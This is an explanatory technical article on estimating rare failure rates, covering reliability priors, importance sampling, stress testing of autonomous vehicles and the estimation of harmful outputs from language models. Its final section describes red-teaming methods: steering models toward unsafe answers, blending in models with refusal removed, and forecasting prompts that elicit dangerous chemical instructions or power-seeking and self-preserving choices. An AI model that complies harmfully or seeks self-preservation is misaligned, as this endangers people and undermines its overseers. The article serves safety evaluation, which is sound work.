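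Before any tests, the worst case consistent with the assessor's prior belief is a 99% chance that the system fails once in 2,000 demands and a 1% chance that it always fails. The chance of failure on the next demand is then about one in 95. Fifty demands without a failure rule out a system that always fails, and the worst case improves to about one in 1,750. With no prior belief, the same 50 demands would give a chance of about one in 50, so nearly all the difference comes from what the assessor believed before testing. However many demands the system handles without failure, the worst case never becomes better than one in 2,000, because the assessor claimed nothing better.

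The result is therefore only as good as the stated belief. If the evidence had justified 90% confidence instead of 99%, the figure after 50 clean demands would be about one in 780. A regulator could ask how often an assessor's 99% claims turn out to be true, but a good answer would require the later failure records of hundreds of assessed systems. In *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, a look back at their earlier paper, Littlewood and Strigini (2011) complain that the industry has collected little evidence of this kind, even about how often "proved" properties turn out to be false.

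For a learned policy, the prior belief would have to rest mainly on simulation and on the records of earlier versions. Both are useful evidence, but simulation depends on how well the simulator matches the road, and the value of earlier records depends on how much retraining changed the policy. The maker must also avoid counting the same evidence twice. If the assessor's confidence is based on the shuttle's 10,000 hours, those hours cannot also count as the test that confirms it.

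### Software that may have no faults

Another kind of prior belief is that the software has no faults. Zhao (2016), in *On the Probability of Perfection of Software-based Systems*, defines perfection as never failing in a specific operating environment, and considers it possible for sufficiently simple software. An assessor can argue for perfection from a short design and a proof, which can be good evidence that a program contains no mistake but are poor evidence that it fails exactly once in a billion hours.

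This belief helps most over long periods. If an assessor has good grounds for giving a speed limiter an even chance of being perfect, the limiter has at least a 50% chance of never failing. A limiter known only to have run for 10,000 clean hours has a 1% chance of surviving the next million. The belief helps less over the next hour because, on the least favourable assumptions about how often a faulty limiter fails, it lowers the chance of failure in that hour only from about one in 10,000 to one in 36,000.

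No assessor can prove that a driving policy will never fail in city traffic, because there is no complete specification of correct driving and no way to check the policy's weights against one. A single failure would also refute the claim, whereas a claim about a failure rate can still hold after several.

The argument is more promising when a simple device, such as a speed limiter, guards a complex policy. Suppose the policy requests a dangerous speed once in 1,000 hours and the limiter has a 1% chance of containing any fault. The pair can fail only if the policy makes the request and the limiter is faulty, which gives a rate of one in 100,000 hours. Multiplying these numbers is safer than multiplying two failure rates, because whether the limiter has a fault does not depend on how difficult the road is. A single mistake by the assessor, such as misunderstanding what speed is dangerous, could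 still affect both numbers. The limiter also does not prevent the policy from hitting someone at a permitted speed.

### Rules that need only moderate rates

Butler and Finelli's argument concerns extreme reliability requirements, which many rules don't need. The Sizewell B nuclear reactor in Britain originally needed a software protection system that would fail no more than once in 10,000 demands. As Bishop and colleagues recount, experts could not agree that the evidence supported this. A review of the whole plant then found that one in 1,000 would be enough, partly because a simpler backup system could provide more of the protection. Showing one in 1,000 at 99% confidence requires 4,602 demands without a failure, compared with about 46,000 for the original target. Regulators licensed the reactor on other evidence, and later tests supported the revised figure with high confidence.

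The revised figure was acceptable only because of the backup. Regulators who allow a moderate failure rate have to identify what will deal with the remaining failures, or show that people can tolerate them. Whether people can tolerate them depends partly on the size of the fleet. One collision per 4,000 hours may be tolerable for one shuttle in one town, but 1,000 such shuttles running at the same time would average one collision every four hours.

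A moderate failure rate can still be too low to demonstrate by testing. Butler and Finelli call anything from one failure per 1,000 hours to one per ten million "moderate". At 25 miles an hour, the death rate for human driving in RAND's report is about one per 3.7 million hours, which is inside that range. Demonstrating that rate takes 11 million hours of driving without a death, which is practical for a company with thousands of robotaxis in service but not for the maker of a single shuttle.

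Littlewood and Strigini deny ever setting a fixed limit on what can be demonstrated, although other writers have credited them with figures such as one failure in 10,000 demands. In their 2011 article, they maintain that their basic message is still valid but say the limit depends on the system, the evidence and the money available for tests. Cheaper computers have made very long simulated tests possible, so the main doubt becomes whether the simulator is realistic and whether the program that checks the results can recognise a failure, rather than whether there are enough trials. If they rewrote their earlier paper, they would mainly put more emphasis on how confident anyone can be that a reliability claim is true.

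Some engineers conclude from this argument that regulators are right to certify software by checking that developers followed good practice, since nobody can demonstrate a rate of one failure per billion hours. Littlewood and Strigini object that good practice does not guarantee that rate either, and that an honest calculation would at least show how little confidence the evidence justifies.

When the evidence falls short, they see three options: use the system with limited confidence, keep it out of service, or set a less demanding requirement, perhaps only for its early years. They regard the third as a political decision about acceptable risk. The town could do this by licensing one shuttle at a limit of one collision per 4,000 hours and tightening the limit as the shuttle logs more hours without a collision. The people on its streets would bear the risk during those hours, so the town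 would have to decide whether the service is worth that risk to them before it knows how safe the shuttle is.

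## Importance sampling and other ways to estimate rare failures

The shuttle's maker could replace road hours with simulated ones, but if collisions are very rare, nearly all the simulated trips will be uneventful too. It can learn more from each run by simulating dangerous situations more often than they occur in service, then correcting the estimate for the difference. This is importance sampling, a leading method of rare-event estimation, which deals with probabilities too small to measure by ordinary sampling. Engineers developed it mostly for physical systems, but researchers now also apply it to language models.

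Suppose the sun is low on 1% of the shuttle's trips. The maker simulates 100,000 trips, makes the sun low on half of them, and sees 50 collisions, all in low sun. Low sun was 50 times as common in the test as in service, so each collision should count as a fiftieth of a collision, which gives an estimate of one collision in 100,000 trips. Without this weighting, the estimate would be one in 2,000, which is far too high. An ordinary simulation of 100,000 trips would have produced about one collision, too few for a useful estimate.

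### The weighted estimator

Let *x* stand for everything about a trip that the policy does not control, such as the light, the traffic and the noise in the sensors. Let *p*(*x*) be the probability of that situation in service, and let *f*(*x*) be 1 if the policy fails in it and 0 if it does not. The failure probability *μ* is the sum of *p*(*x*)*f*(*x*) over all situations. The tester picks another distribution, *q*(*x*), from which to draw the test cases, then multiplies and divides each term by it:

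*μ* = Σ *p*(*x*) *f*(*x*) = Σ *q*(*x*) · [*p*(*x*)/*q*(*x*)] · *f*(*x*)

The right-hand side is an average over situations drawn from *q*, with each failure weighted by *w*(*x*) = *p*(*x*)/*q*(*x*). To estimate it, the tester draws *n* situations from *q*, runs the policy in each, adds up the weights of the runs that failed, and divides by *n*. In the low-sun example, each collision has a weight of 0.01/0.5, or one-fiftieth.

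This estimator is unbiased, meaning that its average over many repeated tests equals *μ*. That holds for any *q* that gives some chance to every situation in which the policy can fail. But a single test can still be a long way from the average. The variance of the estimate is

(1/*n*) · [Σ *p*(*x*)² *f*(*x*)/*q*(*x*) − *μ*²]

The sum becomes very large if *q* seldom produces a failure that is fairly common in service, because the tester then divides by a tiny *q*(*x*). The variance is zero if *q*(*x*) = *p*(*x*)*f*(*x*)/*μ*. This distribution produces only failures, in the same proportions as in service, and gives each one a weight of exactly *μ*, so a single run would reveal *μ*. Beh, Flayac and colleagues (2026), in *Consistency considerations for rare-event importance sampling*, call it the "zero-variance" distribution. Practical methods can only approximate it, because the tester would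 have to know which situations cause failures and the value of *μ*, which the test is meant to find.

The ideal sampling distribution changes slightly if the policy fails only some of the time in a given situation. Uesato, Kumar and colleagues (2018) show in *Rigorous Agent Evaluation* that the tester should sample each situation in proportion to its frequency times the square root of its failure probability. If two situations are equally common, but the policy fails once in 100 runs in the first and once in 10,000 in the second, the tester should run the first ten times as often. This ideal also depends on failure probabilities that nobody knows in advance.

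### A worked example

Suppose a single random disturbance affects the policy, such as the error in its measurement of the distance to a pedestrian. The disturbance is normally distributed with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and the policy fails whenever the disturbance exceeds 5. The true failure probability is about 2.9 in 10 million. To estimate it with a relative error of 10%, meaning that the standard deviation of the estimate is a tenth of the true value, ordinary sampling needs about 100 failures and therefore about 350 million runs.

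If the tester instead draws disturbances from a normal distribution centred on 5, half of the runs fail. The weight of a disturbance *x* is e^(12.5 − 5*x*), which is 3.7 in a million at 5 and 2.5 in 100 million at 6. Averaging the weights over all runs, counting each run that did not fail as zero, gives an estimated failure probability of 2.9 in 10 million. The tester needs only about 570 runs for a relative error of 10%.

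A sampler that causes more failures can be less efficient. With a distribution centred on 8, 99.9% of runs fail, yet the tester needs about 46,000 runs. Most failures in service are only just above 5, and this sampler rarely produces them. When it does, the run's weight is so large that it can change the whole estimate. With a distribution centred on 3, too few runs fail, and the tester needs about 6,000.

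### Algorithms that look for the failures

In the example, the tester knew that failures start at 5. Nobody knows where a driving policy's failures start, so testers use algorithms that find them during testing. Most of these algorithms need a score for how close each run came to failure, such as the smallest gap between the shuttle and a pedestrian.

Multilevel splitting, also called subset simulation, turns one small probability into a product of larger ones. As Arief, Bai and colleagues (2021), in *Certifiable Deep Importance Sampling for Rare-Event Simulation of Black-Box Systems*, describe it, the tester sets a series of thresholds and estimates the chance of passing each one, given that a run has passed the one before. In practice, it could work like this:

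1. Run 1,000 random disturbances and keep the 100 that came closest to failure.
2. Make slightly altered copies of those 100 until there are 1,000 again. Reject any copy that falls back below the threshold, and accept the others at rates that preserve their natural proportions.
3. Repeat until a good share of the batch fails, then multiply the shares together.

In the worked example, the thresholds would be at about 1.3, 2.3, 3.1, 3.7, 4.3 and 4.8, and about 29% of the final batch would exceed 5. Multiplying six factors of 0.1 by 0.29 gives 2.9 in 10 million. Reaching a relative error of 10% would take about 40,000 runs if the copies were independent, and more in practice because copies resemble their parents. That is far more than 570, but the tester would not need to know where the failures were.

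The cross-entropy method searches for a good *q* and then uses it for importance sampling. It is named after the quantity it tries to minimise, which measures the mismatch between *q* and the zero-variance distribution. The tester chooses a family of distributions, such as normal distributions with different means, and this choice limits how good *q* can be. In each round, the algorithm draws a batch, keeps the 10% of runs that came closest to failure, and moves the mean to their weighted average. In the example, the mean would go from 0 to about 1.8, 3.3, 4.8 and finally 5.2.

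Adaptive stress testing searches for a likely way for the system to fail, but does not by itself estimate a probability. It uses reinforcement learning to train an adversary that controls the disturbances. In *Importance Sampling and PCA for Finding Failures in Commercial Autonomous Vehicles*, Warner, Eddy and colleagues (2026) let the adversary add noise to a truck's estimate of the nearest vehicle's position. At each step, the adversary's reward is the logarithm of the noise's probability, so less probable noise gets a lower reward. If the run ends without a collision, the adversary receives a further penalty that grows with the smallest distance between the vehicles. It therefore learns to cause collisions with noise that is as probable as possible.

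### The region that the sampler misses

Now suppose the policy in the worked example also fails when the disturbance falls below −4.8. This second region has a probability of 7.9 in 10 million, so the total is 10.8 in 10 million, and nearly three-quarters of real failures are in the new region. A tester who knows only about the first region still samples from the normal distribution centred on 5:

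| Sampler | Runs for a reported error of 10% | Typical estimate, per 10 million (true value 10.8) |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary sampling | 93 million | 10.8 |
| Normal centred on 5 | 570 | 2.9 |
| Half from a normal centred on 5, half from one centred on −4.8 | 690 | 10.8 |

The sampler centred on 5 reaches the second region about once in 2 × 10²² runs. Its estimate is still unbiased, because that one run would have a weight of about 10¹⁶, enough to bring the average up to the right value. But in any practical test, the estimate is too low by a factor of nearly four. The tester couldn't detect this from the results, which would show about 285 failures in 570 runs, a stable estimate and a narrow error bar. Running the sampler 100 times longer would shrink the error bar to 1% without correcting the estimate.

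Arief and colleagues analyse this two-sided problem in general form and prove that, as failures become rarer, the estimate converges to the probability of the known region while the measured relative error stays small. Stopping the test once the error bar is narrow enough does not solve this. *The sample size required in importance sampling* (2015) shows that such a rule will probably end the test after a number of runs that depends only on the chosen tolerance, however badly the sampler fits the problem.

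Beh and colleagues give an exact condition for the estimate to be reliable. The number of runs must be much larger than the weight of a typical real failure divided by the failure probability. That ratio is at most 13 in the example with one region, so a few hundred runs are plenty, but it is about 10²² with two regions. A tester can't use this condition as a check, because calculating the ratio requires knowing what a typical real failure looks like.

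With enough runs, the specialised sampler can become the worse choice. Choi and Glynn (2025) show in *Logarithmic Accuracy in Importance Sampling via Large Deviations* that, in a similar two-sided example, the specialised sampler's accuracy improves at first, then stalls until it starts to visit the second region, which ordinary sampling reaches much sooner. With the numbers used here, ordinary sampling would typically give the better estimate after about two million runs.

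An automatic search can also miss a failure region. If a splitting algorithm scores runs by how large and positive the disturbance is, it discards every run with a negative disturbance in the first round. The cross-entropy method cannot fit two distant regions with one narrow normal distribution. *Enhanced Importance Sampling through Latent Space Exploration in Normalizing Flows* (2025) illustrates a sampler that wastes many of its runs between two failure regions, and proposes searching in a transformed space where the regions are easier to cover. In adaptive stress testing, an adversary that has found one reliable way to cause a collision gets little extra reward for finding another.

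A tester who knows about both regions can draw half the runs from each of two distributions, as in the last row of the table, and reach 10% accuracy in about 690 runs. Finding every region is harder, so *Importance Sampling for Statistical Certification of Viable Initial Sets* (2026) combines importance sampling with an adaptive search for critical regions that ordinary runs would seldom reach.

Ordinary runs can put an upper bound on the probability of the failures a search has missed. If three million runs contain no failure outside the known regions, then the missed regions have a combined probability of at most one in a million, at 95% confidence. This is the same rule of three that applied to the shuttle's failure-free hours, and it requires just as much testing. Importance sampling reduces the number of runs needed to measure the failures a search has found, but it can't reduce the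 number needed to show that any others are this rare unless the tester assumes something about where failures can be.

For example, Arief and colleagues assume that if a disturbance causes failure, so does any disturbance that is more extreme in every respect. They train a neural network to draw a boundary that encloses all the failures, then estimate the probability of everything inside it. Under their assumption, the result is guaranteed to be an upper bound on the failure rate, which is what a regulator needs. The assumption is reasonable for a beam under a growing load, but a learned policy can easily violate it. A shuttle might brake hard when a pedestrian seems to jump two metres sideways, yet ignore a jump of one metre and hit him.

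### Experiments with simulated agents and traffic

Uesato and colleagues at DeepMind published an early demonstration on policies trained by reinforcement learning. One policy drove a simulated car and failed if it hit a wall, and another kept a simulated humanoid standing and failed if it fell. A typical humanoid policy fell only once in 110,000 runs, which gave the researchers too few failures to learn from. They therefore trained a neural network to predict which starting conditions were dangerous, using data from earlier stages of training, when the policies failed more often.

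The speed-up was much larger for finding a failure than for estimating how often failures occur:

| Task | Ordinary sampling | Guided sampling | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Find one driving failure | 1,000 runs | 5 runs | 198-fold |
| Find one humanoid failure | 110,000 runs | 33 runs | 3,100-fold |
| Estimate the driving failure rate | 11,000 runs | 750 runs | 14-fold |
| Estimate the humanoid failure rate | 510,000 runs | 15,000 runs | 34-fold |

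The first two rows show medians over five policies. In the last two, the goal was to come within a factor of three of the true rate 95% of the time. A search can find a failure by locating a single weak spot, but estimating the failure rate requires sampling all the important ones in known proportions. A regulator should therefore not read a 3,100-fold speed-up in finding failures as a 3,100-fold reduction in the testing needed to prove a rate.

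We can place some trust in this experiment's estimates because the researchers checked them against 5 million ordinary driving runs and 20 million humanoid runs, instead of relying on the sampler's own error bars. They could do this only because the failures were not extremely rare and the simulations took little compute. The method also assumes that the final policy fails in similar ways to its predecessors. Retraining might remove every old failure and introduce a new kind, which the predictor would have no data about. The researchers suggest running ordinary sampling in parallel and using its estimate if it finds several failures. This at most doubles the compute, but ordinary sampling would still need millions of runs to find the second region in the worked example.

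*Dense reinforcement learning for safety validation of autonomous vehicles* (Feng, Sun and colleagues, 2023) applied importance sampling to continuous traffic. In the simulator, the surrounding vehicles usually drive as people did in recorded data. At selected moments, a neural network sets the probability that one of them does something dangerous, such as cutting in. Each crash is weighted by the probability of those manoeuvres in natural traffic divided by their probability in the test. Most moments in traffic involve no danger and contain nothing useful for training the network, so the researchers trained it only on the critical ones. In one experiment, they discarded 99.3% of the time steps.

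On a simulated two-lane highway, the car under test crashed about once in 6 million ordinary runs of 400 metres each. In traffic made up of the trained vehicles, it crashed about once in 310 runs. With this traffic, the researchers needed an average of 91,000 runs to estimate the ordinary crash rate to within about 30%, compared with 190 million ordinary runs, a speed-up of about 2,100 times. Without further training, the same traffic also gave accurate results for a second driving model about 1,000 times faster than ordinary testing, which is encouraging for a maker who has to test each new version of a policy.

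To check for bias, the researchers compared 3.15 million of these runs with 234 million ordinary ones. The crash rates agreed, overall and for each type of crash. But at the reported rate, the ordinary runs would include only about 37 crashes, spread over four types. With so few crashes, the comparison could have revealed a missed region as large as the one in the worked example, but probably not one that added only 10% to the crash rate.

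In the same paper, one trained sampler did underestimate the risk. Its network learned from data gathered by following its own current strategy. Crashes became much more frequent during training, which looked like success, but the crash rate estimated from the resulting test was too low. The researchers discovered the error by comparing the estimate with the ordinary runs, and fixed it by gathering the data with a fixed strategy that kept exploring.

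They also tested a real car running Autoware, an open-source driving system, on two test tracks in Michigan. The car drove on the physical track and reacted to virtual traffic. The estimated crash rates converged to within 30% after 156 tests on one track and 117 on the other, while ordinary traffic would have taken more than 20 million tests. The paper's claim of a 100,000-fold speed-up comes from this comparison. Nobody could run 20 million track tests to check the estimates, so the largest speed-up has the least direct evidence of accuracy.

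### Recent searches on a commercial truck and a robot arm

Warner and colleagues tested a commercial system for driving lorries in a simulation where another vehicle cuts in front of the lorry. The system's planner uses a hierarchy of rules to choose among possible paths, so it is not a purely learned policy. But the search uses only the system's inputs and outputs, so it would work the same way on a purely learned policy. The noise in the lorry's estimate of its distance to the other vehicle grows with that distance, and has a standard deviation of two metres at 50 metres.

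The truck had no collisions in 2,000 ordinary runs, whereas a simple academic driving model crashed 40% of the time. After 1,000 training runs, the adversary from adaptive stress testing caused a collision in about 95% of 300 runs, but it mostly used a single pattern of noise. Diffusion-based failure sampling instead trains a generative model on the noise sequences that bring the truck closest to a collision, then repeats the process with the model's own output. It caused only nine collisions in 300 runs, but they were more varied, and the noise that caused them was much less unusual.

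None of these percentages is the truck's failure rate. The 2,000 ordinary runs show, at 95% confidence, that it collides in fewer than about one in 670 such manoeuvres, and the paper does not convert the collisions from either search into a rate. The researchers also chose deliberately pessimistic noise, which they treat as the worst an acceptable sensor would produce. The count of nine depends on the definition of failure. In four of the collisions, the truck could not have stopped in time even at full braking, and the researchers attribute only the other five to the planner.

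The search is still very useful to an engineer. The adversary's noise caused a collision in all 200 runs when the researchers moved the cut-in five metres closer or farther away, which points to a general weakness that the developer can fix. A regulator needs to know how much of the failure space a search has covered. *Diffusion Models for Safety Validation of Autonomous Driving Systems* (2025) scores searches separately on how often they cause a crash and on coverage, meaning how much of the variety of real failures they reproduce. Measuring coverage requires a reference set of failures, which is hard to obtain for a system that almost never fails.

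A long list of failures does not guarantee coverage either. In one set of 52 driving scenarios, *Testing Autonomous Driving Systems* (2025) found only four distinct ones. The other 48 differed from these only in objects that did not affect how the car should drive. The paper also criticises studies that report a failure rate without evidence that it reflects what would happen on real roads.

### From the simulator to the road

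Importance sampling in a simulator estimates the failure rate in simulation. The weights correct for the difference between how the test cases were sampled and the tester's assumed distribution *p*(*x*), but nothing corrects for errors in *p*(*x*) itself. Estimates of rare failures are especially sensitive to these errors. If the disturbance in the worked example has a standard deviation of 1.1 instead of 1, the probability that it exceeds 5 rises from 2.9 to about 27 in 10 million. A 10% error in one input therefore changes the answer almost tenfold, while the reported error bar stays at 10%.

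Errors in how often conditions occur together can matter even more. *Simulating the Unseen* (2025) points out that driving simulators almost always vary physical conditions independently, so they under-represent dangerous combinations such as a slippery road, late braking and poor visibility. If each of these occurs on 1% of trips, a simulator that treats them as independent will combine them once in a million trips. But if heavy rain actually brings all three together on one trip in 500, the simulator makes the combination 2,000 times too rare. A tester who samples it heavily will find the failures but give them weights 2,000 times too small.

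A tester who has recorded every situation and its probability under *q* can recalculate the estimate for a different *p*(*x*) without running the simulator again. A regulator could ask for the failure rate under several plausible assumptions about the weather or sensor noise, and use the highest. Recalculating can't account for conditions that the simulator leaves out. Feng and colleagues varied the traffic and the shape of the road, but they note that a complete test would also cover the weather, temporary changes to the road and digital information, among other things. They call their method unbiased, which means only that its estimates agree on average with those from ordinary runs in the same simulator.

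To correct for the difference between simulation and reality, a tester can run some of the same cases in both. Badithela, Snyder and colleagues (2025) did this in *Reliable and Scalable Robot Policy Evaluation with Imperfect Simulators*, for a robot arm that picked up toy kitchen items using learned policies. Their estimate is the average score over many simulations, plus the average difference between the real and simulated scores in the paired trials. If the average simulated score is 80%, but real scores in the paired trials average eight points below the simulated ones, the corrected estimate is 72%. The confidence interval is valid even if the simulator is poor, though it may be no narrower than one from the real trials alone.

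The savings were modest. For one policy, whose real and simulated scores had a correlation of 0.72, using 60 paired trials and 700 extra simulations narrowed the 90% confidence interval for the average score from 0.187 to 0.16. Matching that without the simulator would have required over 25% more real trials. A second policy had a correlation of 0.59 and a saving of about 20%. When the researchers dropped the hardest starting position, the correlation fell to about zero and the simulations saved nothing. Adding more simulations soon stopped helping, because the 60 real trials limited the precision of the correction.

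These experiments measured average performance, and rare failures are harder to correct for. If a robot fails once in 10,000 real trials in a way that the simulator never reproduces, there is a 0.6% chance that 60 paired trials will include one of these failures. If they include none, the correction for that failure would be zero, and the estimate would leave it out.

Comparing real and simulated values of a quantity that varies on every run uses real trials more efficiently than waiting for failures. A maker could compare the shuttle's real and simulated braking distances at each stop and soon learn whether the simulated brakes were too good. *Towards Certified Sim-to-Real Transfer via Stochastic Simulation-Gap Functions* (2026) goes further by calculating a bound, at a stated confidence, on how far a system's simulated motion can differ from its real motion in any state. The designer can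 then require a safety margin larger than this bound. The bound relies on assumptions about how the system behaves between measured states. Those assumptions are easier to defend for brakes than for a neural network's response to an unfamiliar image.

The town could therefore accept simulation as evidence about hazards the simulator represents well, such as pedestrians stepping out at different speeds. It would still need other evidence about collisions whose causes nobody put into the simulator. Without further assumptions, the maker can show that these occur less than once per 4,000 hours only by driving 12,000 hours on real roads without such a collision, which is as long as the test would have taken with no simulator.

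## Estimating rare failures in language models

The town's shuttle drives one route, but people can type anything into a language model. The model also picks its answers partly at random. It assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or part of a word), draws one, adds it to the text and repeats. The same prompt can therefore produce a refusal thousands of times and a dangerous answer once.

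ChatGPT reportedly receives over 2.5 billion messages a day. Liu, Didier and colleagues (2026) point out in *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models* that at that volume, a failure with a probability of one in a million would still happen thousands of times a day. To show with 95% confidence that a model's failure rate is below one in a million, a developer needs about 3 million answers without a failure. A large developer can generate that many, since ChatGPT receives 3 million messages in under two minutes, but it must also choose the prompts and judge every answer. Showing that the rate is below one in a billion would take about 3 billion answers, so researchers have looked for methods that need fewer.

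### Rare prompts and rare answers

Suppose two models each give a harmful answer to one prompt in a million. Model A does so whenever it receives a particular kind of prompt, which makes up a millionth of all prompts, and never otherwise. Model B has a one-in-a-million chance of doing so on any prompt. A tester who sends one ordinary prompt a million times has a 63% chance of seeing model B fail, but will learn almost nothing about model A. Anyone who discovers model A's bad prompts can make it fail every time, and the developer can block them, but model B has no such prompts.

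Real models fall between these extremes. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) defines a prompt's "elicitation probability" as the chance that the prompt produces a given behaviour. A model's overall failure rate is the average of this probability over all the prompts users send.

A test that collects one answer per prompt can miss most of the prompts that sometimes lead a model to fail. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) sent 313 harmful requests to five open models without trying to bypass their safety training. When Llama-3.1-8B always chose its most probable next token, it answered 1.6% of the requests harmfully. When it sampled tokens at random and answered each request 10,000 times, it gave at least one harmful answer to 74% of them. Qwen2.5-7B also answered 1.6% harmfully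 in the single-answer test, but gave at least one harmful answer to 64% of the requests when it answered each 10,000 times.

### Searching for prompts that cause a rare output

In *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, Wu and Hilton (2024) of the Alignment Research Center studied rare prompts in a very simple form. Their models always chose the highest-scoring token, so only the prompt was random. A "failure" occurred when the model chose one particular token as the next token. They built each prompt by drawing its tokens independently from a fixed list, such as fragments of Python code, so they knew the exact probability of every prompt.

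The models had only one, two or four layers, so the researchers could run 4.3 billion random prompts to measure the true rates. They chose target tokens with rates between one in 100,000 and one in a billion, then gave each method about 65,000 runs to estimate them. The measured rates are rough for the rarest targets, because a one-in-a-billion output appears only about four times in 4.3 billion prompts.

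"Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models" compared two approaches to estimating how often a model produces a rare target output. Importance sampling draws more of the input tokens that raise the target's score. Activation extrapolation does not need to find a prompt that produces the target. Its best version records the network's internal state just before the output for each prompt and splits that state into two parts. It then pairs every first part with every second part, so 1,000 prompts give a million artificial states, and counts how many would produce the target. The count is accurate only if the two parts vary independently.

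Both approaches beat ordinary sampling. Importance sampling was the more accurate, but it depends on finding prompts that produce the rare output. Wu and Hilton give the example of a model that computes SHA-256, a function for which nobody can feasibly find an input that produces a chosen output. A search would find no such input and give an estimate of zero, whereas treating the output as random would give the right probability.

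*Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (Parulekar and Liu, 2026) reports that importance sampling often returned zero for the rarest targets, while extrapolation tended to overestimate. Wu and Hilton had adjusted each method's estimates with a formula fitted to the true rates, which a real tester would not have. Parulekar and Liu's own method, which applies multilevel splitting to the network's internal states, was more accurate than extrapolation in two of the three models when overestimates and underestimates counted equally. When underestimates counted much more, extrapolation could score better because it mostly overestimated. A regulator who fears licensing a dangerous model might therefore prefer extrapolation, even where it is less accurate under equal weighting.

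### Forecasting the worst prompt

Wu and Hilton's importance sampling needs a formula for the probability of every prompt, and nobody has such a formula for the prompts users will type. Jones and colleagues need only a small random sample of prompts to forecast how likely the worst prompt in a much larger set is to elicit the failure.

The method first converts each elicitation probability *p* into a score, −log(−log *p*), using natural logarithms. Extreme-value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with maxima such as the highest flood in a century, suggests that the highest scores should rise roughly in a straight line with the logarithm of the number of prompts. The method therefore fits a line to the ten highest scores in the test and extends it.

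Suppose a developer tests 1,000 prompts, and the worst has an elicitation probability of 1% and the tenth worst 0.01%. About one prompt in 1,000 is then as bad as the first, and about one in 100 is as bad as the second. For simplicity, the line here goes through just these two points:

| Number of prompts | Score of the worst prompt | Its elicitation probability | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | −2.22 | 0.01% | Test |
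| 1,000 | −1.53 | 1% | Test |
| 10,000 | −0.83 | 10% | Forecast |
| 100,000 | −0.14 | 32% | Forecast |
| 1 million | 0.55 | 56% | Forecast |

No prompt in the test failed more than 1% of the time, yet the developer would expect the worst of 100,000 prompts to fail about a third of the time. This forecast depends heavily on the worst few prompts in the test. If the worst one had failed 0.5% of the time, the forecast would be 17%, and if it had failed 3% of the time, the forecast would be 60%.

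Jones and colleagues tried the method on Claude models, using prompts another model had written to elicit instructions for making 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. In most tests, they measured the probability that the model would output one fixed sentence of instructions, which they could calculate from its token probabilities in a single run. They used samples of 100 to 1,000 prompts to forecast the highest probability among 10,000 to 90,000 prompts. The forecast was within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time, but the average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude, a factor of about 50, so some forecasts must have been very far off. The forecasts were too low 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fitted a bell curve to all the scores.

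A fixed sentence doesn't cover other wordings of the same instructions, so in a smaller test on Claude 3.5 Haiku, the researchers drew at least 100 answers to each prompt and searched them for a keyword. The average error was 0.17 orders of magnitude, a factor of about 1.5. They also forecast how often different system prompts (a company's standing instructions to a model) would make the model choose a power-seeking or self-preserving option in multiple-choice questions. Those forecasts were also fairly accurate, but a model may act differently when it has real tools than its multiple-choice answers suggest.

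The method assumes that users' prompts will resemble those in the test. The researchers checked it only on sets of prompts up to about 1,000 times larger than the test set. Forecasting the worst of 2.5 billion messages from 1,000 prompts would mean extrapolating to a set 2.5 million times larger, which is more than twice as far on a logarithmic scale.

### Rare answers to a single prompt

Physicists often study rare events by repeatedly altering part of a simulated path and keeping the changes that bring it closer to the event. Dorman, Gillman and colleagues (2026), in *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models*, applied this method to a small model trained on children's stories. They gave it the opening of a story about a rhinoceros and looked for continuations with an unusually high reading age. Their procedure cuts a continuation at a random point, has the model generate a new ending,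 and accepts or rejects the result with a probability that favours harder text. They ran it with several strengths of preference for harder text, then combined the samples using weights that undo the preference.

The method in *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models* found much rarer texts than 4.2 million ordinary continuations did, using a similar number of tokens. According to the paper's lay summary, some had an estimated frequency of one in a hundred trillion, which is too rare to check by ordinary sampling. When the researchers doubled the length of their runs, some estimates for the rarest texts changed by nearly their own size, though the researchers think the order of magnitude is probably right.

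Many of the extreme texts were not sophisticated prose. One gave the rhinoceros's friend a name that repeated the syllable "ru" dozens of times, which the readability formula treated as a very long word. A harm score could have a similar flaw, and the search would then find text that scores high without being harmful. The method also needs a score that rises gradually as an answer gets closer to failure. "The agent deleted the database" is either true or false, so the tester would have to invent a measure of how close the agent came to deleting it.

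Angell and colleagues need only a yes-or-no judgment of whether each answer is harmful, because they sample from a deliberately unsafe version of the model. To create it, they compare the model's internal states on safe and unsafe examples, then add the average difference to its internal state as it generates text. This makes harmful answers common, so they use importance weights to correct for the difference in each answer's probability between the two versions. If 500 of 1,000 answers are harmful and each harmful answer has a weight of 0.0002, the estimated failure rate is one in 10,000.

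To keep the weights stable, the researchers tune the strength of the change, mix in some of the original model's probabilities, and can switch back to the original model after the first few tokens. On models with 1 billion to about 14 billion parameters, their estimates matched those from ordinary sampling with 10 to 20 times fewer answers. For example, they could estimate rates of about one in 10,000 from 500 answers.

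The researchers checked their estimates against 10,000 ordinary answers per prompt. If ten of those answers are harmful, the true rate could be from about 0.5 to 1.8 per thousand. The comparison left out prompts with no harmful answers among the 10,000, so it cannot confirm much smaller estimates, such as the method's estimate of five in a trillion for one request to Phi-4.

Small changes in wording can also matter more than the precision of any estimate. The researchers had another model reword 309 of the requests in 25 ways each, without trying to defeat the safety training. For one request, the worst rewording raised Phi-4's estimated chance of a harmful answer from about one in a million to 19%. A low rate for one wording is therefore poor evidence that the rate will be low when another user words the request differently.

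In *Predicting Rare LLM Failures with 30× Fewer Rollouts* (2026), Pernice and Aranguri estimate how often a model complies with a harmful request by extrapolating from less safe versions of it. They take Qwen 3 4B and a copy altered so that it no longer refuses requests. They blend the two models' next-token scores in different proportions, which gives a series of models from unsafe to safe. They then measure how often the blends comply and extend the trend to the original model. For example, if a blend that is 70% original complies 10% of the time and one that is 80% original complies 1% of the time, a straight line on a logarithmic scale gives an estimate of 0.01% for the original.

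The 30-fold saving applies to ranking prompts. Pernice and Aranguri took harmful requests that the model had refused in all of 100 attempts, and split them by whether the model complied at least once in 100,000 attempts. They then measured how well each method separated the two groups. A method that made every estimate 100 times too low would rank the prompts just as well, so the saving does not show how accurate the estimated rates are.

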